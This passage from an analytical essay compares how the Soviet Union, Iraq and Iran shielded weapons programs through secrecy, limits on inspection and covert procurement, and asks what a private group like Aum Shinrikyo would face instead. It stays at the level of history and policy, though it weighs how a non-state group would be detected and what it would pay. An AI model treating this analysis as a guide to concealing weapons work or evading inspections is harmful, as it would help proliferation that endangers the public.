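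The minister gave no reason for the lapse. The most likely obstacle was access to military laboratories, which the 1992 agreement had postponed. Access was reciprocal, so each side had to open its own sites to see the other's, and any of the three countries could stop the process by not agreeing to the rules. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, written before the treaty's 1996 review conference, describes Washington and London as frustrated after more than three years of talks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who still could not say what happens inside Russia's military institutes.

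### A private owner of the same site

If a company had owned Compound 19 in a country with ordinary police and courts, it would have been at risk of exposure from 11 April, when doctors confirmed anthrax. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, so autopsies showing that victims had inhaled the spores would have pointed to a laboratory. Health officials would then have asked patients and their families where the patients had been. Eighteen of the 77 known patients worked at one ceramics factory, directly downwind of the site. Meselson's team located the source thirteen years later from gravestones, interviews and airport weather data. Investigators with complete hospital records could probably have done it in a few weeks.

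A judge would have granted a search warrant, and the company could not have sent its own officers to confiscate the hospital's files. It would have faced prosecution and lawsuits over 66 deaths, and the police could also have searched any second site. In the United States today, possessing the spores without telling the authorities would itself be an offence. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, a 1996 law covered only transfers of dangerous agents, and in 2002 Congress extended registration to every laboratory that possessed them.

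Discovery might take longer in practice. Police did not promptly search Aum Shinrikyo's premises after neighbours complained of a bad smell. But dozens of deaths from a rare disease would be harder to ignore.

The Soviet program's record gives a rough idea of how often a private program might have a fatal accident that infects outsiders. Zilinskas describes three between 1928, when the Soviet program began, and 1979: the plague deaths of 1937, a smallpox outbreak that spread from an open-air test in the early 1970s, and Sverdlovsk. That is one every 17 years, or about 6 percent a year. If each such accident led the police to the site, a private program with the same accident rate would have about a 45 percent chance of being discovered this way within ten years, not counting informers, inspections or other bad luck. Three events are too few to give a reliable rate, and the Soviet Union may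 have hidden others. A small group would also do a far smaller amount of dangerous work than a national program, though perhaps with worse safety equipment.

### What the program's own superiors did not know

Secrecy also harmed the state. Yeltsin said that after the accident Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, had told the defence minister to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had happened until he learned that the military had moved the laboratories to another region. He had reason to play down what he knew, but the transfer to Stepnogorsk supports the central part of his account.

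The Kremlin papers are better evidence because officials wrote them without expecting outsiders to read them. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, replied that there had been no accident at the compound, and the ministry withdrew the idea the next day. In May Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a history of the program so selective that Hoffman concludes officials were lying to their own president.

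People lower down knew less. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, years after President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. American intelligence had encouraged this false belief with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". The Soviet state may therefore have spent heavily to match a program that no longer existed, and few people were in a position to point this out.

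The objection is right about the harm to the state, but most of the evidence concerns politicians and outsiders, not the officers who ran the laboratories. Those officers could apparently recognise failure, since one Biopreparat scientist recalled that the military command considered closing the program in the late 1960s because it was producing so little. Hiding the truth from Gorbachev and Yeltsin hurt Soviet diplomacy but helped the program survive. A small private group would have no president to deceive, but it would still have to keep its work secret from the police.

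## Iraq before and after 1991: inspections and imports

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program from inspectors who visited twice a year. Its government had agreed to the visits, which in practice covered only the places it had declared. After Iraq lost the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country and kept an embargo on its trade. Iraq still had its territory, soldiers and secret police, so comparing the two periods gives some idea of how much it had benefited from immunity from inspection and freedom to import. The comparison is rough, because the war also wrecked many of the sites and left Iraq's government facing the countries that had defeated it.

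### Inspection of declared sites

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state reports what nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors visit those places to measure the material and check it against the reports.

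IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne, who led one of the inspections after the war, recalls that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information.

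Sources disagree on whether the law or the agency's habits kept inspectors out of the other buildings. Former American inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a paper on the standard safeguards agreement, calls this a misconception, because the agreement covers all material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. But routine visits went only to agreed points in declared buildings. The agency had to request a special inspection to look elsewhere, and without outside information it had no grounds for choosing where to look. Iraq's undeclared work therefore escaped inspection mainly because the agency did not know where it was.

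The inspections may have helped Iraq, since other governments could take a clean report on a quarter of Tuwaitha to mean that the whole country was clean. The owner of a private laboratory, by contrast, can't choose which rooms a police search warrant covers.

### The Osirak strike

Accepting inspectors did not make a site safe from attack. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that was under IAEA inspection. The Security Council condemned the attack but imposed no penalty on Israel. Iraq's guards and legal rights could not stop a government willing to ignore them, and Iran faced the same problem in 2025.

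Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it did, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources to argue that the attack started a covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

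Iraq's nuclear effort certainly grew. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats Reiter's estimate that it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The strike on Osirak can't account for all of that increase, because Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, also made the weapon a higher priority.

The slower route affects Iraq's value as a benchmark. Iraq spent part of its budget on working in secret under the threat of another attack, so the budget already includes some of the cost of imperfect protection. It should therefore understate an outsider's costs by less than the Manhattan Project's budget does, since that project was never bombed or visited by foreign inspectors.

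### Licensed imports and export credit

During the 1980s Iraq was at war with Iran and had oil to sell, and Western companies wanted its business. It openly bought many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Iraqi government even bought one of its suppliers, Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, England.

British prosecutors later put Matrix Churchill executives on trial over their exports. Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* recounts that ministers tried to withhold documents that supported the defence, but the judge rejected most of their claims. The trial collapsed after the minister Alan Clark admitted knowing that the company was exporting machine tools that could make shells. Part of the government had not wanted to enforce the policy that the exporters were breaking.

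The scandal led to a judicial inquiry under Sir Richard Scott, which reported in 1996. The minister who presented the report to Parliament quoted its finding that Britain had licensed no "ammunition, guns, tanks, bombs, mines and the like" for Iraq (Hansard, 1996). That finding is compatible with the Matrix Churchill case, because a machine that can make shells is not itself lethal equipment. A US House subcommittee counted 771 American licences for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth about $1.5 billion, though companies did not ship everything the licences allowed.

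Foreign governments also helped with credit. Britain's Export Credits Guarantee Department insures exporters against customers who fail to pay. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* reports that the department's exposure in Iraq was £658 million in 1990 and that it had little prospect of recovering the money. If Iraq repaid none of it, British taxpayers subsidized Iraq by that amount, and the subsidy would not appear as a grant in any weapons budget. But the sum covered British exports of every kind, and the nuclear program's share was probably small.

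Other purchases needed secrecy as well as money. In July 1991 Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some came from Iraqi ores and the rest from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. That year, inspectors concluded that Iraq had run a "large, secure, well-funded, and highly successful" procurement network for its enrichment and weapons work.

An ordinary company can also get an export licence and credit insurance for machine tools, so a state has less of an advantage in buying them than it seems. The advantage is much larger for uranium, because a seller can believe that a country with reactors and a safeguards agreement has a lawful use for it. A group with neither would have to explain why it wanted any.

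### Inspection without consent

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and let the IAEA destroy or remove it. A parallel commission had the same task for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq's first declaration denied that it had any material usable in nuclear weapons. Its second, on 27 April, added a little, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls it selective because it left out much larger amounts of material.

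The first team of 35 inspectors arrived on 14 May. They found most of the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared before the war, but no direct proof of a secret program. They did notice that a site called Tarmiya, declared as a transformer factory, had far more electrical capacity than making transformers could explain. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large objects near Tuwaitha.

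A second team searched for those objects in June. Soldiers refused to let it into one military camp, and by the time the government gave way three days later, the equipment was gone. The inspectors then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving at the back. Colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, despite warning shots from Iraqi personnel. In a 1991 report, the IAEA named Abu Ghraib and Falluja as the two sites where Iraq denied access and removed material against the chief inspector's orders.

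On 7 July, 54 days after the first team arrived, Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium. Routine inspections over roughly the previous decade had found none of this work. The guards at the camps had delayed the inspectors by several days, but each refusal gave the Security Council another reason to threaten Iraq.

Iraq used the same tactic in September, when a team found weapon design documents in two buildings in central Baghdad. Officials held the inspectors in a car park from 24 to 28 September to get the papers back, with television cameras present. The team kept enough to prove that weapons work was under way, and Iraq acknowledged the research in October. Inspectors then supervised the destruction of the enrichment equipment. They shipped the unused highly enriched reactor fuel out of the country in November, and in March 1992 they ordered the demolition of buildings at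 Al Atheer, a weapons development site.

The IAEA's action team, which ran the inspections, started with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff, and borrowed inspectors for each trip. The low cost of such a small team is slightly misleading, because it depended on photographs and tips from national intelligence services and on the threat of force from the countries that had won the war. A police force investigating a private group in its own country would have its own informers and power of arrest.

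Even with these powers, inspectors did not find everything quickly. In 1995 the IAEA reported that Iraq had finally confirmed that one enrichment program was in a northern suburb of Baghdad, as the agency had long suspected, and not at Tuwaitha, as Iraq had claimed for years. Iraq also said it had planned to turn its reactor fuel into metal by April 1991, but the bombing that January interrupted the work. Regular measurement of the fuel had therefore not deterred Iraq from planning to take it. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but perhaps too late. Iraq's last biological weapons plant survived until the United Nations destroyed it in 1996. Iraq had lost its immunity from inspection, but it could still keep some secrets for four or five years because it controlled its territory and the people who knew them.

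### The embargo and the final search

The Security Council imposed the trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 687 then made disarmament a condition for selling oil again. Iraq had exported roughly 2.5 million barrels a day before the invasion. At $17 a barrel, it lost about $15 billion a year in sales, more than the entire nuclear program had cost. By the time limited exports resumed under UN supervision in December 1996, the loss had reached almost $100 billion. Not all of that loss came from hiding weapons, since the embargo began over Kuwait, but Iraq might have ended the embargo sooner by telling the truth in 1991.

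After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for what remained of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the Acronym Institute, it had more than 1,200 British and American experts and could go anywhere in the occupied country. In October 2004 the group's head, Charles Duelfer, presented its conclusions. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and given up its nuclear program after the 1991 war. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported Duelfer's view that the nuclear program never restarted, but that Saddam probably intended to revive his weapons programs if sanctions ended. Duelfer's team found no written plan for doing so.

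It is hard to divide the credit between inspections and the embargo. Inspectors and bombing had dismantled the nuclear program before the embargo had much time to work. The embargo hindered any revival, but less so as the years passed. Duelfer told Congress that sanctions were "in free fall" by 2001 (Los Angeles Times, 2004), and the inspectors had been gone since December 1998. For a few years Iraq had regained much of its freedom from inspection and its ability to import, yet its ability to rebuild the program continued to decay. Money and equipment were short, the scientists were out of practice, and Saddam wanted an end to sanctions more than he wanted a bomb.

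The search also vindicated the UN inspectors, who had returned in late 2002 and found no evidence of weapons. American and other Western intelligence agencies had been sure that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq's record of deception had made its true denials hard to believe, and the mistaken belief that it was still armed with them was part of the reason its government fell.

### Stricter rules that states can decline

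The discovery in Iraq changed the agency's practice first. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material as well as check what states reported. The next year the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused. The agency could report the refusal to the Security Council but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

A new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, followed on 15 May 1997. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* describes it as a voluntary addition to a state's existing agreement. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a state that accepts it must tell the agency about research connected with nuclear fuel and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and must give inspectors multiple-entry visas lasting at least a year. The agency can also ask to see undeclared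 places, and the export reports help it notice purchases like Iraq's. The protocol therefore reduces both a state's immunity from inspection and its freedom to import.

The IAEA reported that 144 states had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025. Six of them lacked the comprehensive safeguards agreement that Iraq had signed, which matches the number of recognised nuclear powers (five) plus India, whose protocols all differ greatly from the standard text. At the end of 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. A protocol doesn't quickly establish that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Of the 137 states with both documents in 2024, the IAEA had reached that conclusion for 75. For 61 others, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material they had declared.

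States have defended their right not to join the protocol. A resolution at the agency's 2023 General Conference, quoted by the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace, calls joining "the sovereign decision of any State". Russia has also opposed making the protocol compulsory.

Saudi Arabia's proposed nuclear agreement with the United States shows how much a government can still negotiate. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says the kingdom has not signed the protocol. The text allows inspections only at declared sites, with two hours' notice if inspectors are already on a covered site and 24 hours' otherwise. The IAEA's head called the terms "very satisfactory", and the agency's board later approved them, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief* in The Times of Israel. American lawmakers had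 not yet approved the wider deal.

Under such terms, inspectors in 1980s Iraq could have entered the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if the agreement had covered the whole site, but they still could not have gone to Tarmiya. Private groups cannot negotiate these terms because the agreements are open only to states.

### Does a state's backing damage its own program?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that a state can be a poor sponsor of nuclear weapons projects. *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) states that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 failed for good, and most of the successful ones took much longer than expected. Hymans blames the way governments manage scientists. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he said that most recent attempts came from "neo-patrimonial" states, where officials owe their posts to a ruler's favour and politics overrides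 professional judgement. He named Saddam's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya as clear examples. He said such states had often found ways around international controls, but their projects were still inefficient or failed outright.

Hymans's book calls Iraq's effort a "fruitless quest", and the results fit that description. Iraq had thousands of scientists, ample money and about ten years, but no bomb when the war began. Iraq told the IAEA that its plan to use the reactor fuel was behind schedule. Mark Hibbs, who reviewed the book for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from its cases that success depends heavily on how leaders organise and manage a program. According to a scholars' roundtable published by ISSF, Hymans's theory holds that internal causes matter more than external ones.

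Other evidence from Iraq is less favourable to the theory. Thorne wrote that the documents seized in Baghdad showed a "large, well-organized, and well-funded" program, though it is hard to tell from organisation charts and payrolls how well people worked. Braut-Hegghammer found "gross inefficiencies", yet she also concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon by 1991. If she is right, bombing and inspectors stopped a slow program that might soon have succeeded. The Osirak strike had also pushed Iraq onto a harder route, so some of the delay came from a loss of protection rather than bad management.

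Braut-Hegghammer also disagrees with Hymans about what went wrong inside the Iraqi program, blaming too little supervision within a bloated state rather than too much political meddling. In War on the Rocks she writes that scientists ran the Iraqi and Libyan programs mostly without interference from the ruler. Iraqi scientists joked that they worked on "unclear physics". Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science, his scientists told him only part of what was happening, and they did not always know what he wanted.

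Both accounts are further evidence that state budgets overstate the technical cost. But Hymans compares states with one another, and in his theory the successful ones had professional institutions that shielded scientists from politics. A private group won't necessarily have such institutions just because it isn't a government. If everyone in it depends on one leader's approval, its scientists may have the same reasons as Saddam's to hide bad news.

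## Iran: what a state pays when others stop respecting its protections

Iraq lost its immunity from inspection by losing a war. Iran had suffered no such defeat when the United Nations imposed sanctions on its nuclear program in December 2006. It still had its territory, army, secrecy laws and treaty right to civilian nuclear energy, and it kept using all of them. Other governments penalized it for doing so, and very little of the resulting losses appears in its nuclear agency's budget.

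Iran has long denied seeking a bomb, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003. The dispute is over its uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations and, at higher levels, material for bombs. Enrichment plants took most of the Manhattan Project's money, so Iran is a useful comparison for the most expensive step in building a bomb, even though it has no known weapon.

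### The cost of sanctions

*Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013), a Carnegie Endowment report, puts the nuclear program's cost in lost oil revenue and foreign investment at "well over $100 billion". The report doesn't show how it reached this total, but two of its figures add up to $100 billion. Cancelled energy contracts were worth as much as $60 billion in 2010, and oil revenue was as much as $40 billion lower in 2012 than in 2011.

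The figure of $40 billion for Iran's lost oil revenue in 2012 is plausible. Exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 0.9 million in September 2012, as the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and banned insurance for the ships that carried it. At about $110 a barrel, roughly the price at the time, a loss of 1.6 million barrels a day would come to $64 billion over a full year. The loss for 2012 would be smaller because exports were higher earlier in the year.

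The investment figure is weaker. A cancelled contract costs a country the project's income, not the full price of building it, and the foreign company would have kept some of that income. But the two figures leave out most of the damage to the rest of the economy. The Iranian currency lost nearly 80 percent of its value between 2011 and 2012. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

Iran's direct spending was far lower. The nuclear agency's official budget was around $300 million a year, and a rough estimate put the cost of the plants that produce and enrich nuclear fuel at $1 billion. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, cost almost $11 billion. Ten years of the agency's budget, the fuel plants and Bushehr come to about $15 billion, so sanctions up to 2012 cost more than six times as much. Few Iranians could have made this comparison, because the government banned open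 press coverage of the nuclear issue and even members of parliament's budget committee could not see a detailed account of Bushehr's cost.

Later estimates of the damage are larger and less certain. *Will Iranians Finally Get Rid of the Nuclear Burden?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, claims that Iran has lost $1.5 trillion in oil and goods trade since 2012, about four times its yearly output. That total depends on how much Iran would otherwise have sold. Stanford Iran 2040 Project's *Iran's Exports Under Sanctions* (2026) found that oil and other exports began to recover in 2021. By 2024 they exceeded their level under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which had limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

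Sanctions can do large damage even if exports recover, because exports might have grown much more without them. Spruk (2026) tried to estimate this lost growth with the synthetic control method, which combines data from other countries to model how Iran's economy would have developed without its confrontation with the West. The comparison countries all had normal relations with the West. Spruk found large, lasting losses in output, foreign investment and non-oil exports after 2006–2007. These losses reflect the whole confrontation, and nobody has isolated the share due to enrichment.

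### Buying under an embargo

Iran began to lose its freedom to import long before the UN acted. After the 1979 revolution and the seizure of the American embassy, Western countries refused to deliver machinery that Iran had already bought, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The German builder of the Bushehr nuclear plant abandoned it after Iran had spent about $2.8 billion on it, and Iraqi aircraft bombed the site seven times during the 1980s war. Russia eventually finished the plant, and by 2013 it was negotiating to build a more advanced reactor in Turkey for $4 billion. Vaez and Sadjadpour argued that Iran couldn't get such prices mainly because it insisted on enrichment, though bombing and decades of delay account for part of Bushehr's cost.

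Middle East Forum reports that Iranian officials admit sanctions have raised the cost of ordinary imports by 20 to 25 percent. Iran has imported about $800 billion worth of goods since 2012. If that total includes the surcharge, importers paid at most $130 billion to $160 billion extra, and less if costs were lower while the nuclear agreement was working. A supplier of sensitive equipment takes a greater legal risk than a seller of wheat or car parts, so it probably charges a higher premium.

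The closest evidence on sensitive equipment comes from North Korea. In Brookings' *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), the transcript of a public event, John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a study of North Korea's state trading companies, some of which buy for its weapons programs. Over three years they interviewed defectors who had worked for these companies, to learn why North Korea's missile and nuclear tests kept improving although the Security Council tightened sanctions every year or so.

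They answered that sanctions had changed the market for middlemen. Private Chinese firms faced more risk when they bought goods for North Korea, but they asked for higher commissions instead of refusing. The North Koreans paid, and the higher fees attracted more capable firms, which made the purchasing more sophisticated. Sanctions did have the intended effect on large Chinese financial firms that wanted to do business in New York or Zurich. These firms hired compliance staff to keep them clear of North Korea.

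Park and Walsh gave no figure for the rise in fees when they presented the study, so it can't be used to calculate a price premium for a budget. Jonathan Pollack of Brookings, who commented on the study at the event, noted that they had interviewed only a small number of people, apparently in 2014, and had to trust what those people said. He also asked whether there was a limit to the fees North Korea could pay. Sanctions may not have been the only cause of the change. Park attributed it partly to ordinary globalisation, because China's growth had brought in foreign manufacturers and given buyers of every kind better middlemen.

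The North Korean buyers had help that only governments could provide. Many had diplomatic credentials, which let them live in China for years and learn the market. In 2009 the Chinese premier visited North Korea and concluded agreements that, in Park's view, signaled to Chinese companies that trading there was legal. North Korea also earned money inside China from coal. A private group would have none of these advantages. It would probably have to pay middlemen more for the same risk, and some might prefer to report it. But Park and Walsh interviewed people who had bought for a state, so their study is not evidence of what a private buyer would pay.

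Even at a premium, Iran could not get enough of some goods. The enrichment plant at Natanz had room for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but by 2013 Iran had been unable to run more than 12,000 there. Vaez and Sadjadpour attributed this mainly to export controls on materials for making centrifuges. The lost time and capacity therefore probably hurt Iran more than the middlemen's fees did. Even if middlemen had doubled the price of everything in the $1 billion fuel plants, the extra cost would have been about one percent of the estimated loss from sanctions.

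### Concrete, a mountain and missiles

Iran built Natanz in secret, under 25 feet of cement and concrete. At one point, construction used all the cement produced in the country. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Outsiders exposed both plants before either was producing in quantity, though a count of exposed sites misses any that stayed hidden.

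Building Fordow inside a mountain limited it to 3,000 centrifuges, 6 percent of Natanz's capacity. Vaez and Sadjadpour expected Iran's plants to have cost significantly more than similar ones elsewhere because of the bunkers, dummy buildings and air defences, but they could not estimate how much more.

Air defence alone could have cost as much as the plants. Press reports valued Russia's 2007 contract to supply Iran with S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at about $800 million. Russia suspended the sale in 2010, citing UN sanctions, and delivered the missiles only in 2016. The missiles could also defend cities and air bases, so counting their full price as part of the nuclear program would overstate the program's cost. Schwartz had the same problem with American army units, whose costs he had to divide between nuclear and conventional war.

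Concrete and missiles gave little protection against sabotage and assassination. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Iran blamed Israel for the assassination of four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Western governments regarded Fakhrizadeh as the former head of Iran's weapons work.

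The program survived these losses partly because a government can train replacements. Under the Shah, the nuclear agency increased its scientific staff from 67 in 1974 to 862 in 1977 by paying foreign universities to teach Iranians. Many left after the revolution, but the new government brought some back and sent others abroad to study. A group with only five specialists might not recover from losing one.

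### The strikes of 2025 and the closed sites

Inspections did not protect Iran's plants from attack, just as they had not protected Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, and the visit never took place.

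Israel attacked first, and its targets included senior military and nuclear figures. Radio Farda's *گروسی* reports that the United States then used 14 bunker-busting bombs in an operation against Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Fordow was too deep inside a mountain for Israel's own bombs to reach, but its depth did not protect it from the American ones.

President Trump said the strikes had completely destroyed the sites. *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026) describes some of the enrichment plants as badly damaged or destroyed. In December 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the three sites still held significant amounts of nuclear material and equipment.

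After the war, Iran used the protection it had left, its power to keep inspectors out, and suspended all cooperation with the IAEA. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo to restart inspections, but *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reported the following month that they had not yet implemented it. Inspectors had returned to some sites, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones for "security reasons".

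A new war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reports disagree on whether it reached the nuclear sites. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says nuclear facilities were hit again, while the Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says they have had no major strikes since June 2025. Both can be right if the later attacks were small.

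In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By mid-November inspectors could still visit only Bushehr, which was undamaged. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It estimated that this stock, if enriched further, could be enough for up to ten weapons. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the inspectors would really be there to find out how well the American bombs had worked.

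Bombing destroyed much of the equipment and ended the near-daily inspections. The attackers had no troops on the ground to let inspectors in, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington research institute, estimated in April that the second war had already cost Iran $144 billion, or 40 percent of its pre-war output, within a range from $50 billion to $299 billion. The estimate includes lost oil and gas revenue and the cost of replacing what the strikes destroyed, but FDD says it leaves out lost foreign investment and damage to the workforce. Washington Examiner's *Estimated Iranian economic damage from war approaches $150 billion* reports that nuclear sites, missile and drone plants, air bases, ships and air defences made up half of the direct damage. Trump has repeatedly said the war was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.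 On that view, most of the cost should be attributed to the nuclear program, but Iran's missiles and its long hostility with Israel would have been dangerous even without enrichment.

### The same resistance without a state

Consistent with the second premise, Iran gave its nuclear program the four protections, but they cost little only while other governments respected them. Once those governments objected, oil exporters, importers and taxpayers bore costs many times larger than the nuclear agency's budget. A program budget can therefore understate what the program costs the state, even if it includes guards' wages and the price of land.

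An estimate of a private group's costs should not include Iran's $100 billion. Sanctions hurt Iran because it had oil to sell. A group with no exports can lose only its own assets and its members' freedom, which are all it has, though they may be worth far less money than Iran lost.

Iran's greatest advantage was the time it had after discovery. In the almost 23 years between the exposure of Natanz and the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended enrichment, restarted it, negotiated an agreement and kept its program after the agreement broke down. It could bargain because it had a legal claim to nuclear energy and because attacking it was dangerous. If the police had found a private enrichment plant in 2002, they would have closed it within days, and its owners would have faced prison.

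A government can also pass its losses on to its population. Iran's oil revenue fell in 2012 by more than a hundred times the nuclear agency's yearly budget, yet the program continued because some 75 million Iranians absorbed the loss through higher prices and a weaker currency. A private group has no population to tax, so its members and backers would have to cover every loss.

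## Aum Shinrikyo: a private program behind religious status

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, could not levy taxes, but its most committed followers gave it everything they owned. It grew out of a yoga school that opened in Tokyo in 1984. By 1990 its leader, Shoko Asahara, had ordered work on biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The program is unusually well documented because several people who ran it later agreed to prison interviews. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used those interviews in *Aum Shinrikyo*, their history of the program for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

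### Money, members and property

The group had 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Over roughly the same period, the number of monks and nuns, who handed over all their possessions and cut ties with their families, rose from 3 to 390. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. A 1995 US Senate staff report, reposted on a blog as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The asset figure is hard to check. A court declared the group bankrupt nine months after the attack, but by then donations had fallen and victims were claiming compensation.

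The best figure for Aum Shinrikyo's weapons spending covers only its main chemical plant, near Mount Fuji. The United Nations estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million, or roughly $65 million in 2026 dollars. Zhang's benchmark of $69 million for a well-funded attacker is close to that and may come from the same estimate.

About a hundred members worked on the plant, but it never produced its intended weapon, and the sarin used in the attacks came from small laboratories. As a benchmark, $30 million therefore overstates the cost of what the group used, while a working plant would have cost more. The figure also excludes the land and the cost of keeping thousands of people obedient.

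The group spent another $7 million trying to win political power lawfully. In February 1990 it ran 25 candidates for parliament, and Asahara told followers that he needed a political base to prevent the end of the world. None won a seat, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. Danzig and colleagues treat the defeat as a turning point, after which he decided that ordinary people were not worth saving.

### What registration gave the group

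The Religious Corporations Law of 1951 gave registered religions tax advantages and let them own land and buildings and run businesses to support their work. Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, explains that its drafters had in mind the government's suppression of religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s and wanted above all to protect religious freedom. Under the law, corporations were expected to keep most of their accounts on file but did not have to send them to any authority.

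Aum applied for registration in Tokyo in April 1989. An applicant had to show that it had existed for at least three years, owned its premises and let people join and leave freely. Two months earlier, Aum's leaders had killed a member who wanted to leave. Officials did not know about the killing, but they at first refused to register the group because parents had complained that it was taking in their under-age children. Members then confronted officials, sent protest letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor. The city gave in and registered Aum in August.

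Registration gave the group fairly little in strictly legal terms. An ordinary company could have bought the same land. After the courts revoked the registration in 1995, Mullins notes, members could still practise their religion and run businesses, and lost only the tax advantages and special treatment.

Police caution helped Aum far more. Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult* states that the law made it difficult for the authorities to investigate illegal activity by the group. Danzig and colleagues add that Japanese society gave religions wide freedom and that the police were fragmented. It is unclear how much of this caution came from Aum's registration as a religion. Officials who remembered the wartime persecution of religions might have been just as careful with an unregistered sect.

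Japan also had no law against producing poison gas until parliament passed one in April 1995. Danzig and colleagues write that the police therefore could not prosecute the group merely for making sarin. This is slightly overstated, because the penal code punished preparation for murder, and prosecutors later used that offence against members who had built the plant. But the police would have had to show that someone intended to kill, which a ban on the substance itself makes unnecessary.

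### What it had to supply itself

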